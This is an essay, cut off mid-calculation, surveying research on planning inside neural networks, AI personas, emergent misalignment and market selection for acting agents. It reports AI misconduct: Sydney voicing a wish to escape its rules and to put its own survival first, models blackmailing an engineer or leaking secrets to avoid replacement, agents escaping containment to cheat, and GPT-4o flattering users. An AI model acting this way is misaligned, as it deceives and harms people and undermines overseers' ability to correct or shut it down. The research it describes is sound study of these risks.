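Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaGo, combines a neural network with an external search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, when it chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. Leela's developers trained the network to predict the results of searches by an earlier version, so evidence about it bears directly on whether prediction can produce planning. It is an unusually favourable case, however, because the network learned to predict the output of a planner.

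The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6.

To test this, they made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed the network's preferred move. They then copied the network's activity at one square from the altered position into its computation for the original. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most sensitive of the other squares had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. (This comparison leaves out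 the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons.)

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. It is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero did at least as much damage as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in the probability the network gives the correct move. A simple classifier that read the network's activity identified the third move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for one trained on a network with random parameters.

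This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each, and a search has to compare several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

The network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers reduced the weight the network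 gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

The training objective didn't cause these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move an average of 93 per cent of its visits. The network seems to have learned a general preference for safety that helps it in ordinary games but leads it to the wrong move here. So researchers who find a planner inside a network can't assume that its plans determine what the network does.

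### Plans in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. They supplied neither a search procedure nor a model of the game's rules, so the experiment tests whether a planner develops when nobody builds one in. Because the networks learned to earn reward, the results can't show that prediction produces planners.

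The best-known version has three layers with memory, which it runs three times before each move. It solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. The researchers also tried making it wait at the start of a level, to give it more time to compute before moving. On harder levels, networks of this kind solved about 5 per cent more with this extra time, which wouldn't help a fixed table of responses.

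In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network revised some that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate during five extra steps of computation.

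The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's plan by altering its activity to represent the long one. When they altered the last layer, the player took the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for similar changes in random directions. For routes where the player pushed a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could read box movements from the network up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. They also found that the player sometimes walked in circles before a push it couldn't undo. Its plans changed 60 per cent faster while it circled than at other times, which suggests that circling gave the network time to plan. The network had apparently learned during training to use delay as a means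 of scoring higher. It loses 0.1 points per step and gains 10 for finishing a level, so two wasted steps are worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by more than about two percentage points.

They couldn't find a mechanism that compares the values of rival plans, and concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search in that sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, found such a mechanism. It identified 59 channels, or layers of the network's internal map of the board, that store planned movements. Some connections between channels extend a route by one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last steps, which lets another route develop. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

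Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the group strengthened the connections that extend routes.

This planner's objective differs slightly from its reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the channels don't represent a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that one tends to connect first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take a longer one. The difference is harmless in Sokoban but is an example of an inner objective that developers didn't write.

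### An optimization step inside a sequence predictor

The most direct evidence about predictors comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, only to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. In the simplest case, multiplying each item by a fixed matrix produces the next, and every sequence has a different matrix. The network can't memorize the matrix, so it has to infer it from earlier items in the sequence.

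One way is to guess a rule Φ, measure its total error on the sequence so far,

L(Φ) = ½ Σ (next item − Φ × current item)²,

and adjust Φ in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This is gradient descent, the method developers use to train the network itself. Take the sequence 8, 4, 2, where the rule is to halve each number. Starting from Φ = 0, the slope of the error is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40. With a step size of 0.01, Φ becomes 0.4, and the prediction for the next item is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A second step raises Φ to 0.48 and the prediction to 0.96, close to the correct answer of 1.

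After training, a simplified one-layer network carried out one such step almost exactly. Deeper networks behaved like a faster variant of the method, taking roughly one step per layer, and the next item became easier to read from their activity with each layer. Standard seven-layer transformers made errors of almost the same size as seven steps of that variant. The networks could also learn simple input-output rules from examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them to.

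The same group's earlier *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) had found similar behaviour in networks trained explicitly to solve regression problems, whereas in the later experiments the method developed from prediction alone. The later experiments still used small networks and artificial data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training produces a network that performs one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it doesn't produce plain gradient descent. Neither result establishes what a large language model does with ordinary text.

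*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a network of linked points, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. It also proves that training on suitably chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning can produce this design. This result weakens the objection that small improvements could never add up to a search, at least for this task and with data selected to teach it.

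### An inner optimizer is not yet an inner agent

The sequence predictor adjusts an internal rule until the rule fits numbers already in its input. More computers or a person's cooperation wouldn't help it, because neither appears in the quantity it minimizes. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that regression of this kind isn't agentic behaviour. Developers probably couldn't remove the optimization without making the predictions worse, because the network uses it to predict.

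The chess network deals only with the consequences of moves on a board, and like AlphaGo's move predictor, it wouldn't adapt to new rules without retraining. The Sokoban network comes closest to an agent, because it carries out its plans and responds to what happens. When walls appeared or disappeared during a level in some of Bush and colleagues' tests, it planned new routes. However, its connections encode where each push sends a box, so if engineers swapped the left and right controls, it would presumably keep planning for the old ones. Its objective also covers only what happens on the grid.

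To find an inner agent in a general predictor, researchers would need evidence that one objective guides it in many settings. They could look for a representation of an outcome that stays active across chess, medicine and contracts, then alter it and check whether the model's answers change in all three. Tests like the one with the blue doors could distinguish that objective from anything that just happened to occur with it in training.

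The most convincing evidence would be an aim that made the model less accurate. Suppose a forecaster made unnecessary errors on unrelated subjects, the errors all pushed events toward the same outcome, and they stopped whenever it had evidence that nobody would act on its answer. Its training objective couldn't explain that pattern if the errors still reduced accuracy after accounting for the forecasts' own influence on events. None of the experiments above tested for anything like this. Researchers could run such a test without finding a search inside the network, since Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether a coherent objective requires one.

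### Agents among an ideal predictor's hypotheses

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents might gain influence over even a mathematically ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction. This method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where its data come from. An n-bit program starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor discards programs whose output doesn't match the data and bases its forecasts on the rest.

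Some short programs describe entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might develop in a few of them. These beings could work out that predictors elsewhere give weight to short programs, including the one that describes their own universe. They could then arrange for an easily specified part of their universe to display accurate predictions, such as predictions of the data from a camera on Earth. Once the predictions had been accurate for a long time, they could change an important one to get something they wanted.

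An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and also single out one camera in it, which could take many bits. The agents choose which predictor to influence by their own reasoning, which adds nothing to the length of their program. Their program could therefore be shorter than the honest one. If it were 10 bits shorter, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. Both would fit all past data perfectly, so further accurate predictions wouldn't change the ratio.

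One reply is that no real machine can run Solomonoff induction, and that simulating a universe to predict a camera feed would take an enormous amount of computation, so any serious penalty on running time would nearly eliminate such hypotheses. Another reply is that the agents may not save any bits, may disagree about how to use their influence, or may not think the effort worthwhile. Nobody knows how to estimate these things, which is a good reason not to be very confident in the argument's conclusion.

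The mathematics also limits how often the agents can deceive the predictor. If their program has 1,024 times the honest program's weight and predicts something false with certainty, the predictor gives the truth a probability of about 1 in 1,000. When the prediction turns out to be false, the predictor discards their program, so the agents get roughly one serious lie, though they can choose when to tell it. If people act on the lie in a way that makes it come true, the predictor keeps their program.

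Unlike this ideal, a trained network has one set of parameters that training gradually adjusts, rather than a complete list of rival programs. A weaker version of the worry still applies. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting what people do might require running something like human judgment, including motives, and that a network that can reason about optimization could reuse the same machinery to optimize.

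### Why counting goals settles little

Another argument for inner agents is based on the number of possible goals. Many goals would lead a capable system to behave well in training, and only a few of them are what the developers intended, so training will probably produce one of the others. In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs could label 20 new pictures in 2²⁰, or about a million, different ways, and only one of them is entirely right. Trained networks usually label most such pictures correctly, though this reasoning implies that they will almost certainly do badly.

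Defenders of the argument can answer that we should weight each goal by how readily training would find it, for instance by its simplicity. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the weights rather than on the number of goals.

Counting possible functions can also make agents look almost impossible, but it does the same for good translators, which developers do build. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, calculates what fraction of all functions come close to an ideal agent's. If a function has n values between 0 and M, and each must lie within ε of the ideal value, the fraction is about (2ε/M)ⁿ. With 2ε/M = 0.1 and n = 100, that is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The formula doesn't depend on what the ideal function does, so the fraction is just as small for functions close to a perfect translator's. Kapelko attributes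 the result mainly to the geometry of large spaces and argues that training would converge on agents quickly, although that argument depends on a contestable definition of agency.

This objection applies to reassuring arguments as well as alarming ones, since the nonprofit LawZero uses rarity to argue that its predictor would be safe. Training the same design several times gives better evidence about what training produces. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more Sokoban networks, each trained from a different random start, and found the same kind of planner in all of them.

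## Characters with aims inside language models

A language model can express aims that nobody specified, even if it contains no planner like those in the chess and Sokoban networks. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot running on a version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, to answer questions and summarize web pages. In The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Kevin Roose recounts how the chatbot told him that it wanted to break the rules Microsoft and OpenAI had set for it and become human. It described fantasies of hacking computers, declared that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Fortune (2023) reported that it also said its name was really Sydney and that it wanted to escape the search engine.

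### How predicting text produces a speaker

People write to sell things, win arguments or complain, so a model that predicts their words well has to pick up what they are after. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models infer rough versions of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions from the text so far, and that these inferences then shape what the models write. The idea can be put as a formula:

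P(next word | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next word | author, text),

where the sum runs over the kinds of author who might have produced the text.

Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. From the network's activity partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author 98 per cent of the time. Although the network as a whole did not express a consistent set of beliefs, 89 per cent of its articles kept to the first type's beliefs when he set its starting state to the average for that type.

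Something similar happens with real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 neurons turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints.

The same kind of inference can turn a search assistant into Sydney. Microsoft's instructions described a helpful assistant, but each exchange gives the model more evidence about what kind of character is speaking. Roose had asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide, and science fiction has many machines that secretly want to be free. Suppose the odds start at 999 to 1 against the speaker being such a machine, and each exchange is three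 times as likely in a story about one as in an ordinary help session. The probability that the speaker is such a machine is then 243/(243 + 999), or about 20 per cent, after five exchanges and about 98 per cent after ten.

The chatbot's own replies count as evidence too, because the software adds them to the text that the model continues, so one declaration of love makes another more likely. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares the conversation to improvised theatre, where performers build on what has already happened in the scene. Within days Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, which interrupted this feedback without changing the model.

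### Whether a character's goal is the system's goal

*Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), compares a model trained only to predict text to the laws of physics. Physics governs a hungry fox's movements without being hungry. Likewise, the model can produce a character who wants something without wanting it itself, and could just as readily produce one with the opposite goal. janus proposes that such a model can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to the model's own.

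janus argues against treating the model itself as an agent whose goal is to predict well or to play its roles convincingly. janus would expect such an agent to try to make text easier to predict and to resist being switched off. Ordinary training on existing text rewards neither behavior, because nobody carries out the model's predictions during training and scores the consequences.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) also deny that the underlying model has goals, and point out that it doesn't even settle on one character. Suppose a chatbot plays twenty questions and says it has thought of an object. If the player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one. A character's aims can be just as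 unsettled, because the text so far usually fits many characters.

How a threatened character would act depends on what it counts as itself. Bing's chatbot told a user, Marvin von Hagen, that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. But Shanahan and colleagues note that "its own" could mean the survival of the computers it runs on, every copy now in use, or only the current conversation, and each would call for different actions. The character may also fail because it follows the patterns of fiction, where, as janus observes, ambitious villains tend to be undone by an oversight.

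A goal can do harm even when a model is only playing a character who has it. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows only a car's mileage, and another knows only its age. To play the part well, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. If the first buyer mentioned that she had looked up the age, the chatbot would need a different lie. By the causal test for agency, a system that adjusts its lies like this is an agent with respect to what the buyers know, at least while it is playing the dealer. If it also has access to email and a bank account, the buyers can lose money.

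The dispute is therefore mostly about how long the goal lasts. A new prompt can replace the dealer with an honest mechanic, but an aim that training has built into a model would persist across conversations. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to models trained only to predict, and acknowledged that further training might make the distinction between the model and its characters less clear.

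### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can change its character beyond that task. They took GPT-4o, which was already trained as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes advocated enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. This suggests that insecure code had the effect only when the assistant had no good reason to write it.

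*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car repair and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect, even though a reward is just a number and contains no example of malice to copy. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

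The researchers then compared features inside GPT-4o, like those in the rhyme experiments, before and after training. Of 2.1 million features, one controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. It also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the models gave any malicious answers in tests.

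The explanation is probably the same shift in probabilities as in the Sydney example. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice than a conscientious one, so training on bad advice gives more weight to such characters and to everything else they tend to do. Here, though, training changes the model's parameters, so the new character is present from the start of every conversation.

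In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find where these characters come from. They trained four open models on subtly harmful advice, after which between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. They then identified features that could cause this behaviour and searched a million web pages for the ones that activated these features most. The search found many pages about villains, domination and abuse, and they trained models on material from these pages. The table gives results for the largest model, Gemma 3 27B.

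| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Train on good medical advice | 0% |
| Train on subtly harmful medical advice | 35.0% |
| Amplify one feature linked to "evil" assistants | 62.1% |
| Train on the web pages, lightly edited | 4.6% |
| Train on AI-written questions and answers based on those pages | 10.4% |
| Train on AI-written questions and answers based on random pages | 4.0% |

Training on the web pages mostly made the model incoherent, while training on questions and answers based on the same pages made it somewhat malicious. Vetter and colleagues suggest that this kind of training links the assistant role to a character the model has already learned, and that text in the form of an assistant's answers does so efficiently. They can't yet separate the effect of that form from the effect of AI-written phrasing. They also don't know whether the models learned anything from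 these particular pages, since the companies have not published their training data.

Rates like these depend partly on how the answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, scored one set of answers with several automatic judges and scoring rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and about 5 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Part of what looks like malice may therefore be a general weakening of earlier safety training. This weakening could account for much of the 10.4 per cent in the table, but it is harder to see how it could account for the 35 per cent.

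Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and afterwards only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

### Measuring a model's character

Researchers can also measure personality traits directly. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues took the difference between a model's activity with and without a trait such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. They called this difference a persona vector and added it to the model's activity to bring out the trait. Maar and colleagues later used a similar method for rhymes. Chen's team also used the vectors to detect changes in character caused by prompts or by training, which supports the idea that prompting and training select from the same stock of characters.

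Christina Lu and colleagues later found a direction that distinguishes the usual assistant from other characters. The assistant and helpful professionals are at one end, and pushing a model toward the other end makes it respond as if it were not an AI assistant. The direction already exists in models that have only learned to predict text, so training as an assistant did not create it. Emotional conversations tended to move models away from the assistant's end, which made them behave less like assistants. Sydney's behaviour fits this pattern, although nobody outside the companies could measure this in Bing's model.

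### The simulated blackmail tests

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" gave models the means to act on a character's apparent aims. Its highlights, reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, describe 16 leading models working in fictional companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. The companies gave the models harmless business goals. The models then faced either replacement by a newer version or a change in company direction that conflicted with those goals. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company, for example by blackmail or leaking secrets. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes an account of an earlier test in which emails revealed that the engineer responsible for replacing Claude Opus 4 was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair.

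In these contrived scenarios, the emails contained a threat, a secret and a way to use it, and the researchers had closed off the alternatives. Anyone familiar with thrillers could predict what would happen next. Gupta and colleagues argue that many such experiments can't distinguish an aim from role play or from confusion about the instructions. In a separate study, some models seemed to resist being shut down, but a follow-up traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

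This criticism is mainly about how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. It doesn't make the behaviour safe, because a threatening email still reaches its target even if the model sent it while playing a role. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no real cases (summary reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Real incidents of other kinds have happened since. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection (in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, September 2026).

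Researchers could learn more by varying whether the blackmail can work. For example, the emails could reveal the affair but also make clear that the replacement will go ahead whatever the engineer does. A model that sends the threat anyway is probably following a familiar script. If it sends the threat only when that could prevent the replacement, it is responding to what the threat would achieve.

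### Assistants as selected characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, drew many of these findings together in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think users are mostly talking to that character.

The account predicts what a model will learn from an example. Developers should therefore ask what sort of character would give an answer, as well as whether the answer is good. For instance, when researchers trained models to use archaic names for birds, the models began answering as if they lived in the nineteenth century. One gave the number of US states as 38. The account also explains why training on insecure code does no wider damage if the prompts explicitly ask for it, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues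 compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

Another prediction is that stories about AI affect how AI assistants behave. The researchers wrote the start of a private reasoning passage for Claude Opus 4, stopping just before it named its secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips. That goal comes from a well-known thought experiment about AI disaster, and nothing in Claude's training would plausibly have rewarded it. If the account is right, adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data should improve assistants' behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour made assistants behave better, and more descriptions of bad behaviour made them behave worse.

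Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour. The possibilities range from a neutral simulation engine, where every goal belongs to a character, to a model that has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. In their example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although neither character does, so a study of the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

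One of their experiments counts against the simplest form of the neutral-engine view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether Claude would solve a probability puzzle (heads) or help poison a city's water (tails). A model that only predicted the rest of the user's message should treat heads and tails as about equally likely, but Claude wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the base model from which Anthropic had trained Claude gave both outcomes roughly equal probability. Later training had therefore changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model writes other characters, or the model itself may have acquired preferences, and the experiment doesn't show which.

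### What imitation supplies and what later training adds

By imitating human writing, a language model can portray characters who have goals and pursue them as people usually do. These characters can also want to survive, since survival is one of the most common themes in that writing. A model trained only to predict text can express these goals without any training on the effects of its words. But it can also express the opposite goals, and it will drop a character when the text no longer fits that character.

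Later training makes one character the default and rewards results. Bengio distinguishes three kinds of training: reasoning through problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with tools, and winning the approval of human raters or of systems that imitate them. A coding agent rewarded for finishing tasks can learn to cheat, and a model rewarded this way may also learn to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish a task while off. Self-preservation can therefore come from imitation, reward or both, and a threatening email written by a model looks the same in each case.

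Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's behaviour comes from each stage of training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their original training data, which suggests that later training mostly brings out existing abilities. In another study they cite, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Companies now do far more of this later training than they did in 2023, which gives it more opportunity to create goals that don't belong to any character.

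How to remove a goal depends on its source. Starting a new conversation is enough to remove a character like Sydney, which the conversation brought out. Removing a default character takes retraining, though the insecure-code model needed very little. Developers who wanted a model without any such characters would have to change how it learns from human text, for instance by recording who said what, so that it learns a writer's aims as facts about that writer. This change would not remove goals that come from reward.

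## How developers, users and markets selected for action

A model that plays a villain or has learned to cheat can only produce text until somebody connects it to something it can change. Between November 2024 and February 2026, developers published many tools for making such connections. Users increasingly downloaded the ones that let a model act, although nobody had planned that shift for the whole market.

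### The tools people connected to AI models

Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer writes a small program, called a server, which offers one or more tools to any agent that supports the standard. A calendar server might let an agent look up appointments, add them and delete them, which makes three tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public tools from 19,388 servers and had a language model sort them into three categories:

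- **Perception** tools read data, for example by searching the web.
- **Reasoning** tools analyse data or ideas, for example by working through a biomedical question.
- **Action** tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

Human experts who checked samples agreed with the model's choice of category 81 per cent of the time. Stein used monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers to estimate how much people used the tools. Action tools' share of use rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the 16 months, and from 21 to 71 per cent among tools made by registered companies.

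What developers offered was quite different from what users took:

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (overlaps with the other rows) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

A general-purpose tool works in an open environment, such as the whole web or a computer desktop, rather than with a single service. Microsoft's Playwright server, for example, lets an agent operate a web browser. General-purpose servers stayed at about 21 per cent of those published, but their share of downloads grew from 41 to 50 per cent, so the growth probably came from users' choices rather than from a change in supply. Tools for controlling browsers and computers also accounted for much of the rise in action tools. Servers with the ability to act made up 94 per cent of all general-purpose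 server downloads.

Most of this activity is programming. Software and other IT work accounts for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads, so a typical action may be editing a file. High-stakes uses are rarer, and the medical tools Stein found could process images but not authorize prescriptions. Finance is an exception, as the number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

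Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A developer may install a server and never call it, while a program that sets up a new virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time. The counts also leave out remote servers, ready-made chatbot connectors, and tools that companies build privately. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The table is also limited because its first column covers every tool and its second only those with download counts.

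Even so, downloads of reading and reasoning tools appear to have grown alongside those of action tools, rather than being displaced by them. Monthly server downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If about 35 per cent of the February 2026 downloads were for reading and reasoning, that is roughly 4.9 million, some 60 times the January 2025 total for all tools.

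AI systems also began helping to build the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. A server counted if it had even one contribution labelled as AI-assisted, so this doesn't mean that AI designed most of them, but the count also leaves out any help that wasn't labelled.

### How goal pursuit can spread without anyone intending it

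Suppose several companies sell AI travel assistants. Selection among them takes three steps:

1. **Variants differ.** One assistant lists flights and another also books them. Among those that book, some stop when a website rejects a payment, while others look for another way to complete the purchase.
2. **People keep the useful ones.** Customers renew their subscriptions to assistants that get them a ticket, and each company keeps the version that completes the most bookings.
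3. **Developers copy the design.** They build the next version from the last successful one, and rivals imitate it.

Suppose a cautious version of a booking assistant completes 80 of every 100 bookings and a persistent one completes 90. A company that compares the two on completed bookings will release the persistent one, even if nobody programmed it to work around obstacles or wanted it to. If some of the ten extra bookings came from skipping a page where the customer should have confirmed the price, the company has selected for that as well, unless it also counts skipped confirmations. YouTube's engineers similarly selected recommenders by keeping the versions with better metrics.

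A small advantage can transform a market if it compounds every month. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over 15 months, so the ratio of their downloads to those of other tools grew about fivefold, from 27:73 to 65:35. That requires the ratio to grow by only about 11 per cent a month, since 1.113¹⁵ ≈ 5.

Stein's figures describe what agents can do, not what they pursue. A user can disconnect an email tool, but persistence, like a coding agent's tendency to cheat, stays in the model until the company retrains it. The company may be reluctant to retrain it because customers are paying partly for that persistence.

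### Competition and deliberate choice

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this process will shape AI more than its builders' intentions do. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between successive generations, and different rates of spread, and he thinks AI systems meet all three conditions. The resemblance doesn't require exact copying, which he illustrates with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome despite Microsoft's monopoly, and Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome.

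Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents with weaker restrictions. An agent whose only rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes achieve more. He also expects oversight to erode as people check an AI's work carefully at first, go months or years without having to correct anything, and then drop the checks to save time. The systems that spread will tend to be "selfish", by which he means that they propagate themselves at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

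This definition is broad. Hendrycks applies it to an AI that takes over somebody's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies it to AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less understandable AI. By the same standard, a spreadsheet program that replaced a bookkeeper would count as selfish. Evidence that systems that are selfish in this broad sense spread is therefore not evidence that deceptive or power-seeking ones will. For deceptive systems to spread, deception would have to bring in more customers than it drives away.

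The main objection is that developers choose deliberately. They decide what to reward in training, test a model before release, and can discard a version that sells well but behaves badly. Hendrycks answers that restraint by some developers won't be enough, because others will build less restrained agents and outcompete them.

His answer is most convincing where customers can't see the harm or don't suffer it themselves. A customer whose agent breaks the law may notice only that it gets results. But a company whose agent has deleted a live database, as some agents have, will probably look for a more careful one. Restraint also doesn't have to make a model less capable, since some of the most capable models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026),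 in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, see as a sign of competitive pressure toward safety. Those commitments are still promises, and developers can select for restraint only if they can measure it.

### How user approval made GPT-4o a flatterer

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, too agreeable. The model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

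OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

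A simple calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

frank: 8 − 3w, flattering: 6 + 3w.

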